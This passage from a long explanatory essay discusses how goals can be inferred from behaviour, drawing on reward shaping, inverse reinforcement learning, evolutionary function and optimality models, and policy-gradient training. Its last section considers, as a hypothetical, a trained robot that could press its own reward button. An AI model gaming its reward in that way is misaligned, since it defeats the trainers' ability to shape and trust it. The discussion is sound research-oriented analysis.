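With either reward, going to the cheese is better than staying in the nest by 1, and staying at the cheese is better than leaving by 1. Shaping lowers the values of both actions at the cheese by 4, the potential of the cheese. But under the shaped reward, the mouse gets −1 for each step it stays at the cheese and 0 for each step it stays in the nest, so it might seem to be a different animal, one that dislikes the cheese and goes there only for the 3 it gets on arrival.

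The mouse can't gain by arriving repeatedly, because it loses 4 each time it leaves. If we instead added an ordinary bonus of 3 to the original reward for each arrival and changed nothing else, going back and forth would have a return of 5.33, while going to the cheese and staying there would have a return of 5. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the converse of the 1999 result, that if a change to the rewards for transitions preserves the best policies in every environment and for every original reward, it must have the form above, apart from rescaling and adding a constant.

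Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that shaping doesn't affect soft-optimal policies either, so we can't discover the potential by studying the mouse's mistakes. We can still learn more about the goal of a mouse that makes mistakes than about the goal of a perfect one, provided we know what rule the mistakes follow. A perfect mouse's behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. If we know $\beta$, we can work out the difference in value between two actions from how often a soft-optimal mouse takes the worse one.

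### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues call a reward function *partially identifiable* when even unlimited data leave more than one candidate. This is a problem only if the remaining candidates give different answers to our question, since otherwise we can use any of them.

The ambiguity from shaping is harmless if we only want to find the best policy. It remains harmless if actions start leading to different states, because the potentials still cancel. However, they cancel only for the discount factor used in the shaping. Suppose the mouse becomes more patient, with $\gamma=0.9$, and we keep the rewards in the table. The original reward still predicts that it will go to the cheese, but the shaped reward predicts that it will stay in the nest, since it would get 3 for arriving at the cheese and lose 9 by staying at the cheese.

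A more troublesome ambiguity arises when an action's result depends on chance. The mouse on the ice, for example, lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75. With no cheese on either side, the mouse might like the right-hand square, getting +1 for landing there and −1 for landing on the left. Or it might like setting off to the right, getting +½ for choosing right and −½ for choosing left, wherever it lands. In both cases, the expected reward is ½ for choosing right and −½ for choosing left, so both goals predict exactly the same behaviour, including the same mistakes. If the ice changes and this probability falls to 0.25, a mouse that likes the right-hand square should start choosing left, while one that likes setting off to the right should carry on as before.

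Skalse and colleagues prove that such goals can disagree without limit. For example, when the mouse chooses right, we could give it −49.25 for landing on the right and +149.75 for landing on the left. The expected reward for choosing right is then still ½ on the old ice, but 100 on the new ice. Skalse and colleagues conclude that many kinds of data are too ambiguous to guarantee that an inferred reward will work in a new environment. Observing the agent in one environment may not tell us which reward is right, even if the right reward is the most "transferable" definition of a task, as Ng and Russell claimed.

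The proof depends on letting the reward vary with both the action and where it leads. If we allow rewards to depend only on the current state and the action, this kind of ambiguity disappears, but that excludes a fixed liking for the right-hand square, which is surely the more natural of the two goals. If we instead allow rewards to depend only on where the mouse lands, a liking for the right-hand square is the only goal left, apart from adding a constant to both rewards. We can remove the ambiguity by assuming the mouse has a certain kind of goal, but we can't tell from the data which kind to assume.

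### Ways to narrow down the goal

Observing the agent in several environments can narrow down its goal, but it can't distinguish the seeker from the bungler. Watching the mouse on both kinds of ice would show whether it likes the right-hand square or just likes setting off to the right, and Skalse and colleagues suggest that combining data from several environments could reduce ambiguity more generally. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this for agents known to be optimal. If we could watch such an agent in environments covering every possible effect of its actions, only the scale of the reward and an added constant would remain unknown. The seeker and the bungler, however, act alike in every environment, because the worst action for a mouse that hates cheese is the best action for one that loves it.

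To tell which goal an agent has, we need independent evidence about its planner, which we might find by looking inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a full house in a poker game against Bob. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting confidently. She has to match his bet or fold, and she matches it. She may want to win money, and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

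If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet if it is below one half. This evidence is useful only if we know that the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that. For a human Alice, we would first have to find out what the signals in her brain represent. (Computational rationality looks for evidence about the planner in the agent's known limits.)

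People can judge each other's desires and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few will be enough to infer the rest from data.

We could also accept a set of possible goals and ask only questions that have the same answer for every goal in the set. This works well for reward shaping, where every goal in the set has the same optimal policy. It works badly if we make no assumptions about the planner, because the set then contains every goal. We would still predict the same behaviour whichever goal we chose, but we would not know how to help the agent.

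### Inferring beliefs as well

Alice expects to win if she wants the money and to lose if she wants to please Bob, so each motive comes with a different belief. The same problem arises even for a perfect planner. A mouse that always turns left may want the cheese and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid the cheese and believe it is on the right.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats the environment as known and looks only for the goal. McGregor and colleagues attribute a goal and beliefs together. They imagine an environment that takes in the system's actions and returns observations, along with a success signal that the system can't see. They call this a *teleo-environment*. If the system's policy maximises the probability that success occurs at least once, we may attribute this goal and these beliefs to the system. The success signal represents the goal, and the imagined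 environment, which may be completely different from the real one, represents the beliefs.

They prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. If a random policy is optimal, each deterministic policy that it mixes must be optimal too, so it can't be the only one. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment in which a single departure from it makes success impossible. So the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time is optimal only for goals and beliefs that make left and right equally good. We can say that it seeks the cheese only if we accept that it sometimes makes mistakes.

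McGregor and colleagues also work out how the attributed beliefs should change as the system acts, and the answer is slightly odd. Suppose you want a letter to reach a friend, who is at home with probability 0.9 and at her office with probability 0.1. You have sent one copy to her home and can send one more, without finding out whether she received the first. The second copy matters only if the first didn't reach her, so it should go to the office. Someone who inferred your beliefs from this choice might conclude that you were certain she was at the office.

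The rule they derive does much the same thing. At each step, it updates the attributed beliefs as if the system had learned that it had not yet succeeded, even if it has. They call this *value-laden filtering*. We can instead use ordinary Bayesian updating if we change the attributed goal so that only the first success counts. You would then still believe that your friend was probably at home, but a second copy arriving there would be worth nothing to you. Both accounts fit your behaviour equally well, so we can't read your beliefs directly from your choices even if we know roughly what you want.

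Limited memory can make it harder to attribute goals and beliefs to an agent. Suppose a driver wants to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always leaves, he takes the first exit, and if he never leaves, he misses both. His best policy is to leave with probability one half at each exit, which gives him a one in four chance of success. For a problem of this kind, McGregor and colleagues show that no attribution of goals and beliefs to the driver can update by value-laden filtering. They also say that their framework can be used to find which attributions are consistent with a policy but not which are better, and they suspect that choosing between them may depend on the limits on what a system can do.

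### Whether goal-directedness depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because we can divide goals so finely. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese, and it may want to eat the cheese now or just secure it for later. Perhaps it only wants to stop being hungry. We can keep adding conditions indefinitely, and in practice nobody specifies a goal precisely enough to exclude all the alternatives.

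They also doubt that looking inside an agent can settle which goal it has, since part of the goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse may have learned to search for cheese but be aware only of looking for something yellow. They cite research in which mice learned to track their progress through a task and didn't need to represent a particular goal to reach it. They think several attributions of goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

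We can accept all this and still call a measure objective relative to a stated goal. MEG always requires a utility function or a class of them, and Rajcic and Søgaard include this condition in their summary of it. Anyone who starts with the same utility function, variables and environment will find that the 80 per cent mouse scores 0.19. Similarly, a passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, but neither speed is a matter of opinion.

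Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about cheese give us candidate goals to test. We can swap one piece of cheese for another to find out whether the mouse wanted the original piece, or put a yellow sponge in the maze to find out whether it just goes to yellow things. We can't test every possible goal this way, but we can test the ones that would make a difference to us.

This reply makes the scores objective, but not the list of candidate goals. A researcher who leaves out the right goal may get a high score for one that merely resembles it. MEG also gives the same score to a utility function and its negative, so we can't use it to determine whether a mouse is a seeker or a bungler, however long the list is.

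Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply them only in appropriate settings. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the title of their paper suggests. They would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations and study features such as persistence without first deciding what the goal is. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that researchers had not anticipated when listing possible goals. But they acknowledge that people's uses of AI agents keep changing, so a simulation based on present uses may not show how an agent will behave later.

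## Explaining behaviour by natural selection

We can't tell which goal an animal has from its behaviour alone, but we may also know how it came to behave that way. Suppose some mice run towards the smell of food and others ignore it, young mice behave like their parents, and those that run leave 5 per cent more young. If one mouse in a thousand has this tendency at first, half will have it after about 142 generations, and after another 142 only one in a thousand will lack it. A mouse alive then runs towards the smell because doing so leads to food. The food it finds comes too late to cause its run, but the food that earlier mice found by running is part of the cause, since without it few mice would have the tendency.

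The philosopher Larry Wright built an account of functions on this idea in 1973. On his account, a thing's function is an effect it has that also explains why it is there. *Function and Teleology* gives the stock example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes throbbing sounds. Pumping is its function because selection for pumping, not for the sounds, explains why animals have hearts. The account also covers windscreen wipers, which are on the car because the manufacturer wanted something to clear the rain. According to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, much of the later literature refines Wright's idea, even where the writers don't see their work that way.

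The philosopher Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample in which gas leaks from a hose and knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The leak is still there because it lets out gas, but letting out gas isn't its function. Many philosophers therefore also require that selection favoured the thing over alternatives because of the effect. The leak fails this requirement, and so does Kenton and colleagues' example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe.

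*Functional Analysis and Etiology* discusses Robert Cummins's objection that what a heart does is irrelevant to why it is there, since it can't pump anything until it exists. This is true of any single heart, but Wright's account relies only on the pumping of earlier hearts, which kept alive the animals that passed hearts on.

### Fisher's argument about the sex ratio

Selection can also explain an outcome when nobody knows the history that led to it. The usual example is the ratio of males to females. In 1710 John Arbuthnot pointed out that London's christening records listed more boys than girls in each of 82 years. He took this as evidence of a purpose. More boys than girls died young, and he argued that God had provided extra boys so that the numbers would be equal at the age of marriage.

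Sober, in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, traces how biologists replaced this purpose with an argument about selection. Carl Düsing gave a mathematical version in 1884, and the geneticist R. A. Fisher extended it in 1930. It goes like this:

1. Every child has one father and one mother. If a generation of $m$ males and $f$ females has $N$ children, the average male has $N/m$ children and the average female has $N/f$.
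2. Members of the rarer sex therefore have more children on average. If 60 males and 40 females have 120 children, the average is 2 for males and 3 for females.
3. Someone with ten sons in that generation can expect 20 grandchildren, while someone with ten daughters can expect 30.
4. If parents differ in their mix of sons and daughters, and their children inherit the difference, the tendency to have daughters spreads and the surplus of males shrinks.
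5. The same reasoning favours sons when females are in surplus, so the population approaches equal numbers from either side.

Step 1 doesn't require monogamy. In a species where a few males father all the young, most males have none, but the average is still $N/m$.

Once males and females are equally common, a parent with ten sons can expect as many grandchildren as a parent with ten daughters. The hypothesis that parents maximise their number of grandchildren then predicts the sex ratio in the population but not in any particular family. Similarly, the goal of the agent in the open grid predicts that it will arrive but not which of the shortest routes it will take.

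Fisher's own version concerns what parents spend, not how many children they have. If raising a son costs $c_m$ and raising a daughter costs $c_f$, a parent gains equally from spending on either when

$$\frac{N}{m\,c_m}=\frac{N}{f\,c_f},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\,c_m=f\,c_f$$

If raising a son takes twice as many parental resources as raising a daughter, the equilibrium has two daughters for every son. Fisher used this reasoning to explain the surplus of male births that Arbuthnot had noticed. Boys die in childhood more often than girls, so the average newborn boy uses fewer of his parents' resources. *Balancing the Last Birth* (2025) offers a different explanation, in which selection equalises the numbers of boys and girls only among last-born children and can leave a bias among births as a whole.

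### Explaining an outcome without its history

The argument doesn't depend on what the sex ratio was a thousand years ago. Given enough generations, a population that was 80 per cent male then and one that was 30 per cent male would both be near equality today. Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, argued that such an explanation isn't causal, because it shows that many different histories would have led to the same outcome. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the example of a cup of coffee that is at room temperature because it has been standing in the office for hours, no matter how hot it was to begin with.

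How much we have to know about where a system started depends on the kind of equilibrium it reaches. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* follows Sober in distinguishing a global equilibrium, which a system reaches from almost any starting point, from a local one, which it reaches only from nearby. Fisher's equilibrium is global, except that an all-male or all-female population can't reach it because it has no next generation. For a local equilibrium, the explanation has to include the range of starting points that lead to it.

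Pendergraft nevertheless regards equilibrium explanations as causal. He gives up the idea that adding causal detail always improves an explanation, but still requires an explanation to contain some causal information. Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, reaches a similar conclusion by separating two questions. The first is why the ratio is now equal, and the answer is a very unspecific cause, that there were always some males and some females. The second is why that cause is a reason for the ratio to be equal, which Fisher's argument answers. Skow compares this to a case in which Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches it. The window is intact because Joan caught the rock. Jill's throw explains why the catch mattered, but it isn't a reason why the window is intact.

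Skow seems to be right that there is a cause here, but he and Sober agree that the explanation can leave out the sequence of past ratios. It must still include how the animals breed. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton considered wasps that lay their eggs in a host, where the young mate with one another before the fertilised daughters fly away. If only one female lays in each host, she will have the most grandchildren by producing just enough sons to fertilise her daughters.

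Sober works through a case with two females per host. An "Even" female has 5 sons and 5 daughters, and a "Biased" one has 1 son and 9 daughters. Each daughter has 10 young. The table shows how many grandchildren each female has through both her sons and her daughters, assuming all the males in the nest mate equally often.

| | Sharing with an Even female | Sharing with a Biased female |
|---|---|---|
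| Even | 100 | 167 |
| Biased | 113 | 180 |

In a mixed nest, the Even female has more grandchildren than her Biased neighbour, 167 to 113. But whichever neighbour a female has, she gets more grandchildren by being Biased, so the bias spreads. Hamilton found that with $n$ females per host, selection favours a proportion of sons of $(n-1)/2n$, which is one quarter for two females and approaches Fisher's one half as $n$ grows. The same criterion, the number of grandchildren, thus predicts different behaviour in different environments, as we would expect of a goal description.

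### How long to stay in a patch

Biologists use the same method to predict what individual animals do. In an *optimality model*, they specify the options open to the animal and a quantity that should affect its reproduction, then work out which option does best. Imagine a bird that feeds in patches and takes time $T$ to travel between them. In a patch it finds food quickly at first and then more slowly, so that after time $t$ it has eaten a share $t/(t+1)$ of the patch. Its average intake is the food from one patch divided by the time for one stay and one journey:

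$$R(t)=\frac{t}{(t+1)(t+T)}$$

The derivative of this has the same sign as $T-t^2$, so intake rises with the length of the stay until $t=\sqrt T$ and then falls.

| Travel time | Best stay | Share of the patch eaten | Food per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/9 |
| 9 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/16 |

The farther a bird has travelled to reach a patch, the more of the food there it should eat before moving on. At the best moment to leave, the rate at which it is finding food, $1/(t+1)^2$, has dropped to its average intake rate, counting travel time. The ecologist Eric Charnov proved in 1976 that this holds for any patch with diminishing returns, a result called the marginal value theorem. A bird can therefore behave almost as if it had solved the equation, without calculating square roots, by keeping track of its usual intake rate and leaving when the patch's rate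 falls below it.

Richard Cowie tested the theorem in *Optimal foraging in great tits* (1977). He put six captive birds in an aviary with artificial trees, whose branches held pots of sawdust with pieces of mealworm hidden in it. Each pot was a patch. To change the travel time without moving the trees, he covered the pots with lids that were either easy or hard to remove. He also measured how the birds' rate of finding food fell as they searched a pot, so he could predict how long they would stay as well as whether their stays would get longer.

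The birds stayed longer when the lids were hard to remove, and their average stays were close to the predicted curve. They tended to stay somewhat longer than predicted by a model that counted only time. The fit improved when Cowie included the energy that birds use in travelling and searching.

We shouldn't expect the fit to be perfect even if the model is right. With a travel time of 4, a bird that stays for 3 units of time instead of 2 loses less than 4 per cent of its intake, and selection against such a small loss is weak. A bird that leaves too early, after 1 unit, loses 10 per cent.

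The model doesn't describe any of the generations in which great tits acquired their foraging habits. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues that many optimality models are equilibrium explanations so idealised that they don't accurately represent the causes at all. *Optimality Explanations* reports that others call them "censored" causal explanations, because they represent selection and leave out everything else that affects evolution. The censored view fits the great tits better, because the model gives us reason to expect the birds to respond to the lids only if longer journeys made longer stays more profitable for their ancestors.

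### What an optimality model can miss

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of dividing an organism into separate traits and inventing a use for each. When one story failed, they said, biologists tried another, and never seriously considered that a trait might have no use. A dome resting on arches always leaves tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels. Those in St Mark's in Venice hold mosaics that fit them so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces for the mosaics.

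Cowie's experiment shows how a biologist can answer part of this charge. He measured the birds' rate of finding food separately from the stays he wanted to predict, so the prediction could have been wrong. His correction for energy looks more like the habit Gould and Lewontin complained about, since it made a model fit that hadn't quite fit before. But a bird's energy use can be measured, so he wasn't free to choose any correction he liked. Sober makes a similar point about the sex ratio. We can compare species that mate at random with species that inbreed, and see whether a bias towards females is more common among those that inbreed. Arbuthnot's hypothesis, by contrast, doesn't predict a particular ratio, because God could have wanted any ratio.

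Tests of this kind support a particular model but don't establish that most traits are adaptations. The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed using optimality models to test that wider claim, by counting the cases in which selection alone predicts a trait accurately. *Optimality Explanations* notes that few biologists, if any, use the models this way.

Inheritance can also keep a population away from the best outcome. A standard example is the allele, or version of a gene, that causes sickle-cell disease. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the allele are better off than people with none, because it protects them against malaria, but people with two copies are seriously ill. Suppose the fitnesses are 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one and 0.2 with two. If the allele has frequency $q$ and people mate at random, the ordinary allele and the sickle allele do equally well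 when

$$0.9(1-q)+q=(1-q)+0.2q$$

which gives $q=\tfrac19$. Selection then keeps the harmful allele at one in nine. About 79 per cent of newborns have no copies and about 1 per cent have two, so only 20 per cent have the fittest combination. They can't pass it on reliably, because half of the children of two such parents inherit some other combination. An optimality model that ignored the genetics would predict that everyone is protected.

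Chance matters too, especially while a variant is rare. In the example of the mice, one in a thousand already ran towards food. If the tendency had begun with a single mouse, it would probably have died out despite its 5 per cent advantage. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed that a new variant's chance of spreading through a large population is approximately twice its advantage, or about 10 per cent here. Variants that make no difference to reproduction can also become universal by luck, particularly in small populations. A trait may therefore be common even though none of its effects explains why. One way to check for this is to look for the same trait in many unrelated species that face the same problem, since chance is unlikely to produce it repeatedly.

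### Whether organisms maximise fitness

Biologists who build optimality models usually don't know which genes affect the behaviour they study. They assume that inheritance is simple enough for selection to produce the best available behaviour, and rely on their results to identify cases where the assumption fails. Alan Grafen, a theoretical biologist, named this assumption the *phenotypic gambit* in 1984.

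Grafen has since tried to justify this practice mathematically. *The formal Darwinism project in outline* (2014) connects the equations for changes in gene frequency with the problem of an agent choosing whatever maximises its fitness. If every individual chooses optimally, selection isn't expected to change any gene frequency, and no new variant could do better. Conversely, if both conditions hold, every individual is choosing optimally. He concludes that we may treat organisms as if they were trying to maximise their *inclusive fitness*, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own.

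The sickle-cell example satisfies only one of these conditions. At $q=\tfrac19$ the gene frequencies are stable, but a new allele that gave everyone who carried it the protection without the disease would spread. Grafen's result therefore doesn't imply that the population is behaving optimally. It also doesn't establish how often real populations satisfy both conditions.

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, is more cautious. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), he argues that no general theorem justifies treating organisms as maximising fitness. He also argues that treating an organism as an agent makes sense only if its evolved traits all contribute to one overall goal, a condition he calls *unity of purpose*. Most organisms meet it to a large degree, because the genes in a body usually benefit equally from its reproduction.

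An animal's genes are not always all selected to increase the same quantity. In *Return to equilibrium*, Collins quotes a case from Hamilton in which sperm carrying a mutant Y chromosome always fertilise the egg, so males with the mutant have only sons. If males mate at random, the mutant has a constant advantage and spreads, and the population becomes increasingly male and shrinks. By Fisher's argument, a male in such a population would have more grandchildren by having daughters, and most of his other genes would leave more copies if he did. "He is trying to maximise his fitness" is therefore a poor description of what he does.

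### Executing adaptations

Even an animal whose genes have no such conflict may do things that reduce its fitness if its surroundings have changed. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach this is usually the sea, and hatchlings that crawled towards it survived more often. On a beach with street lamps behind it, many hatchlings crawl inland and die. Turtles have this habit because it took their ancestors to the sea, but a prediction that hatchlings on the lit beach will go to the sea would often be wrong.

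John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, called organisms adaptation-executers instead of fitness-maximisers. Selection builds mechanisms that, on average, led to reproduction in the environment that shaped them, and animals today run those mechanisms whatever they lead to now. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) applies this to the human taste for sugar and fat, which helped people survive when such food was scarce. Someone whose goal was to leave as many descendants as possible would lose interest in cheeseburgers on learning that they were unhealthy, but the taste doesn't go away when we learn this.

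Yudkowsky concludes that we shouldn't mistake the evolutionary explanation of a desire for its content. The spreading of genes explains why people love their children, but people don't secretly love them as a means of spreading genes. As with the mouse and its contraceptive cheese, the selection criterion explains where the pursued goal came from, but the two may lead to different actions.

How badly a prediction from fitness fails in an unnatural environment depends on the mechanism behind the behaviour. Cowie's aviary was as unnatural as a street lamp, since wild great tits don't have to remove cardboard lids to reach food. The birds still adjusted how long they stayed, presumably because their mechanism for deciding when to leave responds to time and food, which mattered as much in the aviary as in a wood. The turtles use light as a sign of the sea, and the lamps made that sign unreliable.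 To know which kind of case we have, we need to find out what the animal responds to, using the same kind of experiment that distinguishes a mouse that seeks cheese from one that always turns right.

### Why selection might favour a goal other than fitness

Even if selection favours reproduction, an animal that has to learn may reproduce more if reproduction isn't the only thing it wants. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) used simulations to show why in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They separate the *fitness function*, which scores an agent's whole life, from the reward function that the agent learns from. The best reward function is the one that gives a particular learner the highest average fitness across the environments it may be born into. Fitness is itself one of the candidate reward functions, so the best one does at least as well as fitness, and whether it does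 better depends on the learner.

Their agent lives in a 6-by-6 grid with walls and two boxes, which are in corners that vary from life to life. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it stays half-open for one step, during which the agent can eat, and then the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent's fitness is the number of times it eats. It starts with no knowledge of what its actions are worth and improves its estimates by trial and error. With unlimited time it would learn the best policy for whatever reward it had, but its life lasts only 10,000 steps.

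Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions and compared the best of them with the best one that depended only on whether the agent had just eaten.

| State of the agent and the boxes | Best reward found | Best reward based on eating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
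| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

The best reward function rewards the agent for opening boxes, even when it doesn't eat. Agents that learned from it ate more over their lives than agents rewarded only for eating.

The reason is clearest in a second version, in which the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first half of its life. An agent with a reward based on eating gets −0.01 at every step until the food appears, so nothing it does with a box is rewarded more than anything else. The best reward in this version gives −0.01 for a hungry step with a half-open box and −0.05 for other hungry steps. That difference is enough to make the agent open boxes while they are still empty. It learns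 how to reach and open both boxes, so it can start eating as soon as the food arrives. It then runs back and forth between them, while the agent rewarded for eating mostly waits beside one box for it to close.

"It likes opening boxes" would predict the agent's behaviour very well in the first half of such a life, while an observer who assumed it was maximising its food would be baffled. The liking also has to be the right strength. Agents with some of the other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

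These results depend on how fast the boxes close, a rate Singh and colleagues chose so that visiting both would usually be worthwhile. The results show that selection can favour a reward other than fitness, but not how often it does. Singh and colleagues use them to explain why animals play and explore. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new place instead of eating, and children begin to explore too soon after birth to have learned that it leads to food. On this account, curiosity and hunger are both innate rewards that evolved because they helped animals reproduce, though curiosity does so less directly.

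In the simulations, the researchers selected reward functions by trying them one after another. David Ackley and Michael Littman had earlier let goals evolve without anyone choosing among them. In *Interactions between learning and evolution* (1991), they simulated a world with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each creature inherited two neural networks. The first scored how good the creature's situation was and stayed fixed for life. The second chose the creature's actions and learned to bring about situations that the first scored highly. Nothing in the program specified that food was good or predators bad, and a creature with unhelpful scores would learn to do things that got it killed. Populations that could both learn and evolve generally survived longer than those that could do only one.

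## Explaining a trained policy by its reward

Natural selection works on a population over many generations, while reinforcement learning usually changes a single policy a little at a time. We can also study training more closely than evolution, because someone wrote down both the reward function and the rule that updates the policy.

### One training update

Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, and let $p$ be the probability that it turns left. A *logistic policy* stores this probability as a single number, the log-odds $\theta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when $p$ is one half. In the simplest *policy-gradient* method, each trial changes $\theta$ by the reward, times a learning rate $\alpha$, times the rate at which raising $\theta$ would increase the log probability of the action the mouse took. That rate is $1-p$ for a left turn and $-p$ for a right turn, so a rewarded left turn raises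 $\theta$ and a rewarded right turn lowers it. Averaging over the two turns gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta]=\alpha\big[p\,(1-p)\,r_{\text{left}}-(1-p)\,p\,r_{\text{right}}\big]=\alpha\,p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{left}}-r_{\text{right}})$$

If $p$ is 0.5, the rewards are 1 for left and 0 for right, and $\alpha$ is 1, then $\theta$ rises from 0 to 0.25 and $p$ rises to about 0.56. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes learning very slow when the mouse rarely takes the rewarded action.

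| Starting probability of the rewarded action | Average updates needed to reach one half |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 110 |
| 0.001 | About 1,000 |

In a real run, the mouse learns only from the actions it happens to try. Suppose turning left gives a reward of 1 and turning right gives 10, but the mouse starts out turning left 99 per cent of the time. Each left turn is rewarded, which makes the next one slightly more likely. After 100 trials, about half of such mice will never have turned right, and they will be slightly more likely to turn left than they were at the start. When a mouse does turn right, its log-odds of turning left fall by almost 10 at once, and from then on it turns left less than 1 per cent of the time. All these mice had the same reward function and the same environment, so neither explains the difference between them. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects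 on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer", because the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it tries at the start.

Some methods also make the agent less likely to take actions that might have led to a higher reward. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (Turner and Einhorn, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes the phrase "We had a". It gets a reward of 1 for "wedding", 0.5 for "party" and 2 for a party at one particular restaurant. Many methods compare each reward with an estimate of what the model usually gets. Once that estimate is near 1, the reward for "party" is below it and "party" becomes less likely, so the model may never produce the longer phrase that earns 2.

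### When reward explains the policy

Fisher could explain an equal sex ratio without knowing its history because almost every starting point leads there. To explain a policy by its reward in the same way, we need an argument like this:

1. Each update tends to shift the policy towards actions with more reward.
2. Training runs for long enough.
3. The agent tries all the actions that it would have to compare.
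4. The set of policies that the agent could have includes an optimal one.
5. The finished policy is therefore close to optimal for that reward in the training environment.

Whether updates keep shifting a policy towards higher-reward actions depends on the update rule. Turner and Einhorn propose a variant that compares each reward with a prediction for the action just taken, and stops changing the policy once those predictions are accurate. With rewards of 1 for "wedding" and 0.5 for "party", a model that is initially equally likely to write either word ends up writing "wedding" about 62 per cent of the time. Under PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, the figure approaches 100 per cent. Turner and Einhorn also trained a small network to play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. With PPO, the network quickly learned the best strategy, alternating between cooperating and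 defecting. With the variant, the results differed from trial to trial and the network seemed to drift towards choosing at random.

Training also has to last long enough for small differences in reward to matter. In the logistic example, going from 50 to 90 per cent takes 13 average updates, reaching 99 per cent takes a little over 100, and reaching 99.9 per cent takes about 1,000. If the rewards differ by 0.1 instead of 1, each takes about ten times as long. So reward should explain an agent's important choices better than its trivial ones, much as selection acts only weakly against birds that stay slightly too long in a patch.

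The exploration premise is the hardest to satisfy. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) points out that if these theorems applied to people, learning would force us to become drug addicts, because the high reward of drugs would eventually affect the value of every step towards them, however far away they were. But we can decide never to try drugs, and an agent that tried everything once would soon kill itself. Some harm, such as a broken leg, also prevents the agent from going back to compare the alternatives.

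To explain a policy by its reward, we also have to say which policies are possible. Suppose the cheese is on the left 60 per cent of the time and the mouse is blind and can't smell. Its best policy is always to turn left. A mouse that can see the cheese has the same reward but should turn towards it. To explain why the blind mouse always turns left, we have to mention its blindness as well as the reward.

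We can check the argument as a whole by training several agents with the same reward from different starting policies. If they all end up behaving the same way, we can leave the starting policy out of the explanation. The mice that began by turning left 99 per cent of the time would fail this check after 100 trials. Agents that pass may still behave unexpectedly in other situations, as the CoinRun agents did when the coin moved.

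### Whether the agent pursues its reward

A policy can be optimal for a reward even if the agent doesn't want the reward. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx described two opposing demands on whatever plays the role of reward in natural agents. It should be simple enough to be an innate signal for updating behaviour, but also be something of basic value that the agent tries to achieve.

Turner argues that reward updates an agent but usually doesn't become its main goal. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. The argument goes roughly as follows:

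1. Reward makes the robot more likely to do the same thing in similar situations, by strengthening the computations that led to it.
2. Early in training, those computations are about rubbish and bins, not about the button.
3. Training therefore produces a robot that steers towards having the rubbish put away.
4. When the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it has no motive to do so. It also has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish.

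Sam Ringer made a related point in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022). A policy network takes in observations and outputs actions, and the training program then uses the reward to adjust the network. In the simplest methods, the network never receives the reward as an input, so it doesn't get reward as a dog gets a biscuit, which is how people often picture training. But this doesn't tell us what the network pursues, since people can work towards a promotion they have never had.

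One objection to Turner is that training selects policies for high reward, so we should expect agents that try to get high reward. Turner replies that the same reasoning would show that evolution produced animals that try to maximise their fitness, when in fact it produced animals that execute adaptations. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot gets its reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects equally for reaching red objects.

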